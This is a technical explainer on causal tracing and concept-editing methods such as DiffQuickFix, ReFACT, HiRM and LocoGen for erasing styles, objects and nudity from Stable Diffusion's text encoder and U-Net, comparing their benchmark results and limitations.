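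Vig and colleagues treat a neuron or an attention head in a language model as a mediator, a component through which a change in the prompt affects the output. In their example, the model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio is about 13.1. This change is the total effect of replacing "nurse" with "man". To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they leave "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it has for "man". To measure the direct effect, they change the prompt to "man" but hold the neuron at its value for "nurse". A network can process the same sentence under any combination of these changes, whereas a drug trial can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Vig and colleagues found that a small part of the network accounts for much of the gender bias.

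### Tracing facts in GPT-2 XL

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, turned this into a search for facts, using three runs of the language model GPT-2 XL. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", and they store its activations. In the corrupted run, they add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the tokens in "The Space Needle", with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings themselves. In the third run they start from the same noisy embeddings, but overwrite the state of one token at one layer with the stored clean state and let the rest of the computation continue. If $o$ is the right answer, the indirect effect of that state $h$ is

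$$\mathrm{IE}=P_{*,\,\text{clean }h}(o)-P_*(o)$$

where the star marks the corrupted prompt. The total effect is $P(o)-P_*(o)$. In a similar Space Needle example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), the noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one state brought it back to 0.4, the indirect effect of that state would be 0.399.

Over 1,000 facts, the average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points on average. When Meng and colleagues restored only the MLP contributions at that token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. States at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had a large effect, as expected, because the last of these states determines the model's answer.

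They then tested the role of the MLPs by freezing them in their corrupted state at the subject token. Restoring an early layer no longer helped, so its effect had depended on the later MLPs. Freezing the attention layers did not have the same effect. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject while processing the last token of its name. Researchers still use the protocol, including the noise level. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a similar early site in four models that generate text by filling in masked words.

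### The same three runs for a picture

Basu and colleagues adapted this protocol to Stable Diffusion 1.4 in October 2023. They had to trace two networks, the text encoder and the U-Net, and the U-Net runs again at every denoising step. For the prompt "a house in the style of Van Gogh", the procedure for the U-Net is:

1. Generate the picture as usual, with classifier-free guidance, and store the layers' activations at every step. The picture shows a house in Van Gogh's style.
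2. Add Gaussian noise to the word embeddings of "Van" and "Gogh" and generate again. The style should disappear.
3. Generate with the noisy embeddings once more, but at every step overwrite the activation of one chosen layer with the one stored at that step of the clean run. All other layers keep working with the damaged name.
4. Compare the result with the prompt, then repeat step 3 for the next layer.

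The runs presumably start from the same random latent, because otherwise the stored activations would belong to a different composition. In the text encoder, which runs only once per prompt, step 3 restores one layer at one token. The U-Net then runs as usual on the partly restored text vectors.

The U-Net shrinks the image features in its down blocks, processes them at their smallest size in a middle block, and enlarges them in its up blocks. Basu and colleagues trace 70 U-Net layers, with 26 in the down blocks, 5 in the middle block and 39 in the up blocks. Going by their names, 16 are self-attention layers, 16 are cross-attention layers, 16 are feed-forward layers and 22 are residual blocks, which are the convolutional parts of the network. The text encoder's twelve blocks add 24 more layers.

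### How a CLIP-Score makes a layer "causal"

A picture has no probability of being right, so Basu and colleagues use the CLIP-Score instead. For a caption $c$, a restored picture $x^{\text{restored}}$ and a corrupted picture $x^{\text{corr}}$, they define the average indirect effect as

$$\mathrm{AIE}=\big|\,\mathrm{CLIPScore}(x^{\text{restored}},c)-\mathrm{CLIPScore}(x^{\text{corr}},c)\,\big|$$

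and average it over captions. In practice they drop the second term and use only the restored picture's score. The corrupted picture is the same whichever layer they restore, so subtracting its score doesn't change the order of the layers. If the corrupted picture scores 0.20 and restoring two different layers gives 0.28 and 0.23, the first layer is ahead by 0.05 with or without the subtraction.

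Using the restored score alone also avoids a flaw in the formula, which takes the absolute value of the change. Under the formula, a layer that lowered the score from 0.20 to 0.12 would have an effect of 0.08, even though it made the picture worse. But the restored score doesn't show how much restoring the layer raised the score. A score of 0.26 is a gain of 0.08 if the corrupted picture scored 0.18, but only 0.01 if it scored 0.25. A corrupted score that high is plausible for a caption like "a blue car", where noise on "blue" still leaves a car.

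Basu and colleagues set a threshold for each attribute, such as style or colour, to separate causal from non-causal layers. They take ten prompts per attribute and have people judge whether each restored picture is faithful to its caption. They then calculate the average CLIP-Score of each layer that passes for all ten prompts, and use the lowest average as that attribute's threshold on the full set of captions.

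This ties the score to human judgement, but the threshold depends on the weakest layer that passes on ten prompts. If the fourth layer in this example had failed on one prompt, the threshold would have been 0.27, and fewer layers would count as causal. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn that all-or-nothing measures can hide parts of a network that contribute a lot without reaching the threshold, and can single out one contributor among many because it happens to push the result past the threshold. The number of causal layers is therefore less informative than the scores.

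### Where Stable Diffusion's causal layers are

The captions for the full test combine short lists of words:

| Attribute | Example | How the captions are built | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | a photo of a vase in a room | 24 objects, 7 locations | 168 |
| Style | airplane in the style of van gogh | 80 objects, 7 styles | 560 |
| Colour | a blue car | 80 objects, 7 colours | 560 |
| Action | a giraffe eating | 14 animals, 4 actions | 56 |

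Basu and colleagues also wrote 96 captions about viewpoint and 96 about the number of objects. They set these aside because the undamaged model often gets them wrong, so there is no reliably correct output to restore.

Causal layers are spread across the U-Net, most densely in the up blocks, and they differ by attribute. The first self-attention layer restores style but not objects, colours or actions. A residual block in the second down block is one of the causal layers for objects, and a feed-forward layer in the same block is one of those for colour. The cross-attention layer in the middle block restores only actions. Basu and colleagues were surprised to find that, apart from cases like this one, the cross-attention layers were unimportant.

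The text encoder results were much simpler. For all four attributes, tracing showed only one causal state, the first self-attention layer at the last subject token ("Gogh" in the example). Restoring the fourth or fifth self-attention layer at the same token didn't bring the concept back. Both results differ from those for GPT-2 XL, where the important states were in the middle layers and worked mainly through MLPs. An appendix repeats the text-encoder test on Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose encoder has 46 traced layers instead of 24, and reports the same causal state, with sample pictures as evidence.

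This result led directly to DiffQuickFix, which edits that one layer. Anyone relying on the result would first want to know whether it holds for other generators.

### Newer models break the pattern

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, repeated the tracing on four more models. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues label the number of traced U-Net layers for three of them:

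| Model | U-Net layers traced | Causal layers in the U-Net | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 70 | many, spread out | first self-attention layer, last subject token |
| OpenJourney | not given | spread out | no separate result |
| SD-XL | 227 | about 5% | no single causal state |
| DeepFloyd IF | 163 | no strong ones | no single causal state |

Five per cent of SD-XL's 227 layers is about eleven. The main text calls the distribution "extremely sparse", which is inconsistent with the appendix's description of it as only slightly sparser than in Stable Diffusion 2.1. Either way, the one simple finding, a single causal state in the text encoder, does not carry over to the two newest models tested.

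Basu, Rezaei and colleagues conclude that a single state arises only when a model uses a CLIP encoder by itself. SD-XL uses two encoders of the CLIP type, and DeepFloyd uses T5. Their conclusion fits the results, but a comparison of so few models can't separate the effect of the encoder type from the effects of the models' other differences. The team responded by developing LocoGen, which changes the prompt in a few layers instead of restoring activations.

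### Sufficient, but perhaps not necessary

If restoring a layer brings back Van Gogh's style, that layer is sufficient to produce the style in an otherwise corrupted run. Erasing the style through that layer requires something else, that the style disappears when the layer stops supplying it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a component C that depends on components A and B. If C needs both, restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted, even though A is essential. If C needs only one of them, restoring either one works, but removing just one from an uncorrupted network changes nothing.

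The first case probably explains much of the surprising result for cross-attention. When the experimenter restores one of the 16 cross-attention layers, the other 15 still receive the corrupted name. A single layer may therefore fail the test even though the 16 together supply all the U-Net's information about the prompt, since text enters this architecture only through cross-attention. This makes the tracing result weak evidence against methods such as UCE and MACE, which edit the cross-attention layers as a group.

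Basu, Rezaei and colleagues point out that several U-Net layers can each restore the concept on their own, so an edit would have to change all of them. Many of these layers also contain nonlinear steps, which rules out a simple closed-form edit.

The reverse experiment tests necessity more directly by inserting one layer's corrupted activation into a clean run and checking whether the concept disappears. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses this method to find the necessary parts of language models. The prompt swap by Zarei and colleagues, which gave a few blocks a neutral prompt, is similar. This method also has a limitation, because it misses a layer whenever another layer can do the same job. Neither test, applied to one layer at a time, would find a style that appears whenever any ten of the 16 cross-attention layers supply it.

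Restoring several layers together can reveal such joint effects. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* explains that tracing in language models usually restores a window of adjacent layers, often five or ten, whereas Basu and colleagues restore one at a time. But a window also makes the location look sharper than the evidence for any single layer would justify. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared restoring a window of MLPs in GPT-2 XL with restoring its layers separately and adding up the effects. The joint restoration typically gave a peak at least 20% higher, and in the original noise setting it was 40% to 75% higher. Without windows, the peak around layer 15 was fairly weak.

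### A restored activation contains earlier work

Passing the test also doesn't show that a layer stores the concept. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a restored activation in layer $N$ comes from a run in which all earlier layers were clean. The activation can therefore contain what those layers computed, and layer $N$ may only pass it on.

In a diffusion model, a restored activation carries information from earlier denoising steps as well as from earlier layers. By step 30 of the clean run, the latent already looks like a Van Gogh, and every activation computed from it reflects that. Copying one of these activations into the corrupted run therefore brings in information about that image as well as the layer's own contribution.

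The result for style is an example. The first self-attention layer of the U-Net comes before the first cross-attention layer, so it runs before the prompt enters the network. In the first denoising step, its activation is the same in the clean and corrupted runs if both start from the same latent. In later steps, information about Van Gogh can reach it only through the latent, which other layers have changed in earlier steps. The layer therefore can't be where the model turns the words "Van Gogh" into a style, though it may well be important for handling brushwork. This follows from the order of the layers, and Basu and colleagues don't discuss it.

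A further experiment in their appendix gives stronger evidence for the same point. They replaced the whole caption embedding with Gaussian noise in all cross-attention layers after the restored one. Restoring the residual block they had found to be causal for objects still brought the right objects back. They take this to mean that the activations of certain layers act as signatures of visual attributes, strong enough to bypass the text. It could equally mean that the activations already contain a rough image of the object. The evidence consists of sample pictures, so it doesn't show how often this works.

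The type of layer probably matters too. A residual block outputs its input plus a correction, so its output includes what the network has computed along that path so far, whereas an attention layer outputs only the correction. If Basu and colleagues copied the outputs of the layers as listed, restoring a residual block replaced far more of the network's state than restoring an attention layer did, which would favour residual blocks whatever each layer had learned. A fair comparison would require restoring the same kind of quantity for each layer, such as the full set of image features at that point.

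### What the noise does

All these traces depend on how the experimenter damages the prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared adding Gaussian noise with replacing the name by a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". They again traced the MLPs of GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of factual prompts. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16. Replacement made the peak much less visible, and the highest effect was two to five times smaller, depending on the window size. They don't claim that the peak is an illusion. In some arithmetic tasks with another model, replacement gave the sharper result.

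They attribute this to noise giving the model inputs unlike any it saw in training, which stops parts of it from working normally. They tested this with sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In a small GPT-2 model, certain attention heads find the right name and copy it, giving it 58% of their attention on average. When noise damaged the second "John", the heads gave 26% to the right name and 21% to the wrong one. When the second "John" was replaced with "Mary" instead, the heads kept working and picked the other name. The noise had therefore disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information.

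The results also depend on the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda note that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, a language model can still give the right answer. If that happened in an image generator, the image from the corrupted prompt would still show the concept, and restoring any layer would appear to bring it back.

Replacing a word in the prompt, instead of adding noise, can also help locate the layers that matter for erasing a specific concept. Tracing finds whatever differs between the clean and corrupted prompts. If "Monet" replaces "Van Gogh", both prompts specify a painter's style, so tracing should pick out layers that distinguish the two painters rather than layers that handle painting in general. With noise, both kinds of layer can stand out. Removing Van Gogh while keeping Monet requires finding the layers that distinguish them. The noise experiments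 on Stable Diffusion can't identify these layers because they report style as one attribute, averaged over seven styles.

### Is the first layer of the text encoder special?

The CLIP encoder may have a single causal state, in its first block, simply because restoring a state early stops the noise before it spreads. The noise enters through the embeddings of "Van" and "Gogh", and each later block spreads it to more of the tokens that follow. If the experimenter restores the state of "Gogh" in the first block, attention can carry the clean vector to later tokens in the eleven remaining blocks. By the sixth block, those tokens have already absorbed noise several times, and fewer blocks remain to correct it. Early restoration could therefore work best even if the encoder's knowledge of Van Gogh were all in later MLPs.

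This is an inference from how the encoder works, and nobody seems to have tested it in CLIP, but related observations in language models make it plausible. Zhang and Nanda set aside large effects in the first three layers of GPT-2 XL because the first MLP strongly influences the output whatever the task. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found a closer parallel in GPT-J, another language model, where the earliest attention layers had a strong effect at the last subject token, as in CLIP. The paper explains that these layers recognise a name and join its parts together. Restoring other states worked just as well when the attention layers at that token were frozen in their corrupted state, so attention did not seem decisive in recalling the facts.

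Joining the parts of a name could matter for "Van Gogh", since the first self-attention layer is where "Gogh" can first receive information about "Van". But it can't be the whole explanation, because Basu and colleagues found the same causal state for objects and colours, where most concepts are single words such as "dog" or "blue".

Two observations count against the mundane explanation. If early restoration always worked best, GPT-2 XL should also have peaked in its first layer, but it peaked at layer 15. This may be because some names have several tokens, and the last token needs several layers to collect information from the others. The drop in CLIP also seems too sudden. If only stopping the noise early mattered, restoring the MLP right after the first self-attention layer should work almost as well, yet it doesn't count as causal. The threshold may exaggerate this drop. The drop may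 also depend on whether Basu and colleagues restored the token's full state or only the layer's own contribution, which their equations don't specify. If they restored only the contribution, noise would still bypass the layer through the encoder's residual connections, and the result would be harder to dismiss.

A simple control would be to restore the word embedding of "Gogh" itself, before any layer has processed it. If this brought the style back just as well, the tracing result would not single out the first self-attention layer as the place where the concept is stored. Freezing the later MLPs, as Meng and colleagues did, would show whether the restored state depends on them to bring back the style.

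The failure in SD-XL may also be weak evidence about where the model stores knowledge, because SD-XL has two text encoders. Restoring a layer in one leaves "Van Gogh" corrupted in the other, so the test could fail even if each encoder had its own single causal state. Restoring the first self-attention layer in both encoders at once would check this.

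## Editing the text encoder at the traced layer

Basu and colleagues used causal tracing to locate an editing site in the first self-attention layer of the CLIP text encoder, at the last subject token. Their method, DiffQuickFix, changes one weight matrix in that layer and leaves the rest of the encoder and the U-Net unchanged.

### DiffQuickFix: one matrix, one formula

A self-attention layer has four matrices. It uses three of them, $W_q$, $W_k$ and $W_v$, to compute a weighted average of value vectors for each token, taken from that token and the ones before it. The output matrix $W_{out}$ then transforms this average, and the encoder adds the result to the token's own vector. DiffQuickFix changes only $W_{out}$, which has 768 × 768 numbers, or about 590,000.

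The user supplies one or more pairs of captions, such as "Van Gogh" and "painting". For pair $i$, $k_i$ is the attention-weighted average at the last token of "Van Gogh", which is the input to $W_{out}$. The vector $v_i$ is the original $W_{out}$'s output at the last token of "painting". The new matrix should map each $k_i$ to $v_i$ and otherwise stay close to the original.

DiffQuickFix uses the same closed-form edit that TIME applies to cross-attention, with the same penalty for departing from the old weights. The edit works here because there is no non-linearity between the matrix and the target. The softmax comes earlier, when the layer computes its attention weights, so $k_i$ stays fixed while $W_{out}$ changes. The loss is therefore quadratic in the matrix's entries and has a single minimum. If DiffQuickFix changed $W_q$ or $W_k$ instead, the softmax would come between those matrices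 and the output, and no such formula would give the best values.

Editing this early also helps because the change reaches the tokens after the concept's name. DiffQuickFix alters "Gogh" in the first of twelve blocks, so later tokens attend to the altered version in the other eleven. MACE needs a separate step to correct the words around the name.

However, the edit doesn't remove the name from the encoder. The layer adds its output to the token's vector, so the original embedding of "Gogh" bypasses $W_{out}$ and reaches the next layer intact. Later layers then receive this embedding together with the attention output for "painting", a mixture that ordinary prompts don't produce. The formula doesn't guarantee that this removes the style, so the result has to be checked in generated images.

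### What DiffQuickFix achieved

Basu and colleagues tested DiffQuickFix on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten concepts from the Concept Ablation paper. Five were artists (Van Gogh, Monet, Salvador Dalí, Greg Rutkowski and Jeremy Mann) and five were objects or characters (cat, grumpy cat, Nemo, R2D2 and Snoopy). They measured the CLIP-Score between each picture and the name of the erased concept. DiffQuickFix lowered this score by about as much as ESD and Concept Ablation did.

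An edit takes less than a second, reportedly 1,000 times faster than these two fine-tuning methods. The speed comes mostly from the closed-form solution rather than from finding the right layer, since TIME is about as fast without searching for a layer.

The same formula can update facts. Before the edit, the model drew Donald Trump for "the President of the United States". The edit paired the phrase with Joe Biden, who held the office at the time. Other edits covered the British monarch, the president of Brazil, the US vice president and the captain of England's Test cricket team. The CLIP-Score fell from 0.28 to 0.23 for captions with the outdated fact and rose from 0.22 to 0.29 for captions with the new one.

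Erasing all ten concepts at once gave scores similar to single edits. In the sample pictures, prompts for R2D2 produced generic robots. A larger edit removed 50 popular artists at once, and the average CLIP-Score between the pictures and the artists' names fell from 0.29 to 0.21. Pictures of the wrong person scored 0.22 in the fact test, so 0.21 is roughly the CLIP-Score of a mismatch, although the two tests used different kinds of captions.

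To look for side effects, Basu and colleagues erased one of the ten concepts at a time and generated images of the other nine. The CLIP-Scores for those images hardly changed, and a model with Van Gogh's style erased could still imitate Monet. But few of the ten concepts are similar to each other, and the test covers only single edits. Basu and colleagues give no such scores for the model with the 50 artists erased, although UCE's side effects grew with the number of artists erased.

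In sample pictures, the edit mostly held for the rewording "a house in the style of Dutch artist with one ear" and the misspelling "van gog", but it failed for "Starry night painting". Basu and colleagues point out that this prompt shares no tokens with "Van Gogh". That can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt about the one-eared artist shares none either. Perhaps the unedited model never strongly associated that prompt with Van Gogh.

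Erasing a concept by its name can also fail when a prompt implies the concept without naming it. After an edit replaced "Eiffel Tower" with "Taj Mahal", prompts about the scenery of Paris still produced images of the Eiffel Tower.

### ReFACT edits a different part of the same encoder

A few months before DiffQuickFix, *ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023) edited the same text encoder without tracing it first. It changed the second of the two matrices in one block's MLP, following the view from work on language models that MLPs store facts. This matrix holds 0.24% of the model's parameters and is four times the size of $W_{out}$.

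The user gives an edit prompt ("The President of the United States"), the current answer ("Donald Trump") and a target ("Joe Biden"). ReFACT then works in three steps:

1. It runs several prompts that contain the edit phrase and averages the input that the matrix $W$ receives at the last subject token ("States"). This average is the key $k_*$.
2. It searches by gradient descent for a vector $v_*$ to put in place of the MLP's output at that token. The search brings the encoder's end-of-text vector close to the one for "Joe Biden", and keeps it far from those for "Donald Trump" and for unrelated captions.
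3. It changes $W$ so that $k_*$ produces exactly $v_*$:

$$W'=W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia, summarises the inputs that ordinary text produces. It protects other concepts by changing how the formula measures an input's overlap with $k_*$. Suppose $k_*=(1,1)$ and $C$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, meaning that ordinary text uses the first direction more than the second. The output for an unrelated input $(1,0)$ then changes by 20% of the full edit, compared with 50% if $C$ were the identity matrix. DiffQuickFix lacks this protection because its penalty treats all directions alike.

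Arad and colleagues compared ReFACT with TIME on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used TIME's own test pairs and a new set of 90 roles and appearances called RoAD, and CLIP judged which of two descriptions fitted each picture better. Efficacy in this table is success on the edit prompt itself, and all figures are percentages:

| Test set | Method | Efficacy | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
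| TIME's pairs | TIME | 83.2 | 64.1 | 76.0 |
| TIME's pairs | ReFACT | 98.2 | 88.0 | 79.2 |
| RoAD | TIME | 52.2 | 42.7 | 75.4 |
| RoAD | ReFACT | 93.4 | 86.8 | 95.4 |

The comparison on RoAD puts TIME at a disadvantage because TIME needs source and destination prompts that share words. For swaps such as apple to avocado, Arad and colleagues could apply TIME only to the padding tokens. After 90 successive edits to one model, ReFACT worked almost as well as after a single edit. It is slower than DiffQuickFix, taking up to two minutes per edit, because it has to search for $v_*$. It also has trouble with faces. When ReFACT was used to add glasses to a celebrity, it changed the whole face, while TIME did not. Editing a different layer helped little or not at all.

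### What ReFACT implies for the single causal site

If the first self-attention layer were the only place where an edit could work, ReFACT should fail, since it never touches a self-attention layer. Instead it works almost anywhere. Arad and colleagues tried the MLPs of the first eleven blocks in turn on small validation sets. Efficacy was between 91% and 99% on TIME's pairs and at least 99.6% on RoAD. They chose the tenth block for the first set and the eighth for the second because these had the best balance of generality and specificity. (They probably left out the twelfth because no attention layer follows its MLP, so a change at "States" could no longer reach the end-of-text token.)

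Yet Basu and colleagues report that DiffQuickFix has no effect in any self-attention layer after the first. The two results are compatible because the methods set a layer's new output in different ways. DiffQuickFix copies the output that the layer gives for "painting". In a late layer, this output may be a small addition to a vector that already carries Van Gogh's meaning, so copying it changes little. ReFACT searches for a vector that moves the encoder's final output to the target, even if the layer would never produce that vector for a real prompt. If the vector is strong enough, it can override what the earlier blocks have added.

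This explanation is untested, but it suggests that a successful edit is weak evidence of where the encoder stores a concept. The name's information passes through every block before reaching the U-Net, and an edit can redirect it at many points. The tracing result may still help explain why a simple copy works in the first layer.

Arad and colleagues also used ReFACT to compare layers. They edited a prompt for a doctor so that the doctor would show one of six emotions, and the emotion was more visible when they edited the lower layers. Most of their other edits worked better in higher layers, so the best layer depends on what is being changed.

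### HiRM: update the first block, set the target in the last

Nudity is a harder target than an artist's name because many different words and contexts can produce it. In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (ICLR 2026), Lee, Kim and Hwang tested DiffQuickFix on 931 prompts from I2P. The share of pictures flagged for nudity fell from 24.81% to 7.09%, but the CLIP-Score on 1,000 everyday captions also fell, from 0.310 to 0.273.

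They then tried pushing the first block's output for nudity prompts towards random vectors. Only 0.75% of pictures were flagged, but the CLIP-Score fell to 0.187. They suggest that the early blocks hold basic features shared by many concepts, and that a concept takes on its full meaning only in later blocks. Changing the early features therefore damages everything built from them.

Their method, High-Level Representation Misdirection (HiRM), separates the place of the edit from the place of the target. It trains all the weights of the first block, both self-attention and MLP, but computes the loss in the twelfth. If $h_t$ is the vector there at token position $t$, the loss is

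$$\mathcal L=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t-c\,r_t\rVert^2$$

The method has two versions, HiRM-R and HiRM-S. HiRM-R uses a random direction for each $r_t$ and sets $c=500$. HiRM-S sets $c=1$ and uses the vector that a replacement prompt produces at the same position as $r_t$. For nudity, no replacement prompt is obvious, so HiRM-S calculates $r_t$ instead. It takes the difference between the vectors for prompts such as "naked woman in the apartment" and "woman in the apartment", then subtracts it from the vectors for a nudity prompt.

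Because eleven more blocks lie between the trained weights and the target, HiRM has no closed-form solution and needs gradient descent. Training takes only 15 to 50 passes over a single short prompt and uses no list of concepts to protect.

An ablation supports placing the target in a late layer. Lee, Kim and Hwang always trained the first block and varied only the layer where they computed the loss. With the target at the output matrix of the last self-attention layer, 2.47% of the 931 prompts gave flagged pictures and the CLIP-Score was 30.14, close to the original model's 31. Moving the target to the first block's MLP reduced the flagged share to 0.75% but lowered the CLIP-Score to 18.72. With the target at the last block's MLP, 13.10% of the prompts gave flagged pictures, so the choice within the last block also matters.

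Every version in this ablation trained the first block, so it can't show whether the traced block is the best one to train. ReFACT's results suggest that training other blocks might work equally well.

### Results on styles, objects and nudity

For styles and objects, Lee, Kim and Hwang used UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark built on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on stylised images. A classifier judges the style and object in each picture. "Erased" is the percentage of pictures in which it no longer found the target, and "kept" is its accuracy on the other styles or objects, so higher is better throughout:

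| Method | Styles: erased | Styles: kept | Objects: erased | Objects: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 98.40 | 60.22 | 94.31 | 39.35 |
| MACE | 54.69 | 89.85 | 67.65 | 98.52 |
| DiffQuickFix | 96.40 | 93.91 | 94.00 | 98.37 |
| HiRM-R | 95.50 | 89.31 | 93.20 | 98.18 |
| HiRM-S | 96.20 | 92.67 | 96.20 | 97.77 |

This table is better evidence for DiffQuickFix than its original tests, because a classifier checks many neighbouring styles. DiffQuickFix, though older, beats HiRM-R in all four columns and is slightly ahead of HiRM-S on styles. HiRM's more elaborate objective improves only object erasure, by about two points. However, the prompts name each concept in a fixed phrase, so the results don't cover rewordings.

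HiRM has a clear advantage in erasing nudity. The next table gives the percentage of prompts that still produced a flagged picture. The I2P prompts are ordinary text. MMA-Diffusion supplies 1,000 ready-made adversarial prompts, and UnlearnDiffAtk optimises 142 prompts against a model using that model's weights.

| Method | I2P | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiffAtk | CLIP-Score on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
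| Unedited model | 17.80 | 67.90 | 78.17 | 0.315 |
| UCE | 0.89 | 11.60 | 35.21 | 0.306 |
| MACE | 1.19 | 1.60 | 41.03 | 0.293 |
| DiffQuickFix | 2.02 | 21.20 | 53.52 | 0.289 |
| HiRM-R | 0.96 | 8.00 | 22.54 | 0.304 |
| HiRM-S | 0.66 | 3.30 | 19.01 | 0.306 |

HiRM-S improves on DiffQuickFix in every column, but nearly one in five optimised prompts still gets past it. Basu and colleagues had expected such attacks to work on their own method, DiffQuickFix, because the U-Net can still draw the concept when given a prompt that the edited encoder doesn't redirect.

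HiRM has so far done less well at erasing several targets at once. When Lee, Kim and Hwang trained a separate LoRA for each of six styles and averaged the LoRAs, the model erased 88.33% of the targets but kept only 65.56% of the other styles. They attribute this to the simple averaging.

### One encoder, many uses

Many image generators use the same CLIP text encoder, so an edited copy can serve several of them. Lee, Kim and Hwang connected encoders edited with DiffQuickFix and HiRM-R to a U-Net that had been fine-tuned with a LoRA to make more attractive pictures. In the samples, both encoders suppressed the target concept without further training.

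They also put the HiRM-R encoder into FLUX.1-dev. On one set of adversarial nudity prompts, the share of flagged pictures fell from 88.42% to 37.89%, and the CLIP-Score on everyday captions stayed at 0.308. With the DiffQuickFix encoder, 57.89% were still flagged. Both erasures are partial, probably because FLUX also sends the prompt through T5, which neither method changes. Adding the HiRM-R encoder to a FLUX model already edited with EraseAnything lowered the flagged share from 29.47% to 3.16%.

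The edited encoder's side effects also carry over when it is paired with another U-Net. Lee, Kim and Hwang combined an encoder edited against nudity with a U-Net from which another method had erased 50 celebrities. Recognition of the celebrities that the erasure was meant to preserve fell from 88.48% to 79.30%, although the encoder edit did not target them.

Other software that uses the edited copy of the text encoder will also behave differently. An image search for "Van Gogh" would look for something closer to "painting", and anyone computing CLIP-Scores needs a separate, unedited copy. Safe Latent Diffusion relies on a written description of unwanted content, so it could become weaker if the edited encoder no longer represents that description properly.

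The most serious consequence of editing only the text encoder is that anyone with the model's files can undo the edit. Basu and colleagues warn that such a person could fine-tune the encoder on Van Gogh paintings until the style returns, but no training is needed. The original CLIP encoder is a public download and the U-Net is unchanged, so putting the original encoder back restores the original generator exactly, including every erased concept. For these users, the edit is no harder to undo than an output filter. It suits a company that runs the model on its own servers, which is the use that Lee, Kim and Hwang intend for HiRM.

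## Swapping the prompt in a few layers with LocoGen, and editing them with LocoEdit

Putting the original CLIP encoder back undoes DiffQuickFix but not an edit inside the U-Net. Causal tracing gave little help in finding where in the U-Net to edit, because restoring one cross-attention layer at a time rarely brought a concept back. Basu and colleagues therefore reversed the test in the same 2024 paper that extended tracing to newer models. Their search method, LocoGen, gives a few cross-attention layers a prompt without the concept's name and checks whether the concept disappears from the picture. LocoEdit then changes the key and value matrices of those layers.

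### How the search works

LocoGen gives some cross-attention layers a different prompt from the rest, the same swap that Zarei and colleagues later used to check their ranking of transformer blocks. To find the layers behind Van Gogh's style in a model with $M$ cross-attention layers, LocoGen goes through these steps:

1. Choose $m$ adjacent layers. Give them "a painting", and give all the other layers "a house in the style of Van Gogh".
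2. Generate a picture from the same starting noise as the unaltered one, keeping this division at every denoising step.
3. Do the same for $N$ prompts that mention the style, and average the CLIP-Scores between the pictures and the original prompts.
4. Move the window along by one layer and repeat, until it reaches the last layer.
5. Take the window with the lowest average. If its score is still above a chosen threshold, increase $m$ by one and start again.

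The search starts at $m=1$, so it ends with the smallest window that removes the style. For objects, the second prompt names something similar or more general, such as "robot" for R2D2 or "dog" for Snoopy. For facts, it gives the new answer, such as "Joe Biden" for "the President of the United States". The score then measures how well the picture matches the new answer, and the best window has the highest average score.

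Suppose a model has five cross-attention layers, its unaltered pictures score 0.32 and the threshold is 0.25. With $m=1$, the five scores all lie between 0.29 and 0.32, so changing one layer at a time never brings the score below the threshold. With $m=2$, the four windows score 0.31, 0.30, 0.22 and 0.29. Only the third is below the threshold, so LocoGen returns layers 3 and 4. Apparently, either layer can supply enough of the style when the other doesn't.

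Basu and colleagues say that LocoGen measures a direct effect, whereas causal tracing measures indirect effects. By Vig and colleagues' definition, LocoGen's effect would also be indirect, because the chosen layers receive exactly the keys and values that "a painting" would produce, while the other layers keep the original prompt and respond to the resulting changes in the image features. A difference that matters more for erasure is that LocoGen tests whether the chosen layers are necessary for the concept, while tracing tests whether one layer is sufficient.

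Both prompts are ordinary text, so the search also avoids the noisy embeddings that made causal tracing hard to interpret. The combination is still unusual for the U-Net, which never received two prompts at once during training.

The choice of second prompt affects what the score measures. In one illustration, Basu and colleagues use "a painting of a house", which keeps the object, but their appendix gives the replacement as "a painting". With the shorter prompt, the chosen layers no longer receive the house or Van Gogh. The CLIP-Score with the original prompt falls if either one disappears from the picture, so the layers with the lowest score could be ones that matter for the house rather than the style. Scoring each picture separately against "a house" and "the style of Van Gogh" would distinguish the two cases.

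### Why the search tries only adjacent layers

A full search would try every set of $m$ layers, which makes

$$\binom{M}{m}=\frac{M!}{m!\,(M-m)!}$$

candidates. A window of $m$ adjacent layers can start at any layer from the first to number $M-m+1$, so the restricted search has only $M-m+1$ candidates. (The paper's pseudocode stops one window earlier, at $M-m$, which looks like a slip.) The saving is small for Stable Diffusion 1.5 but very large for SD-XL:

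| Model and window size | All sets of layers | Adjacent layers only |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, $m=2$ | 120 | 15 |
| SD-XL, $m=3$ | 54,740 | 68 |
| SD-XL, $m=5$ | 12,103,014 | 66 |

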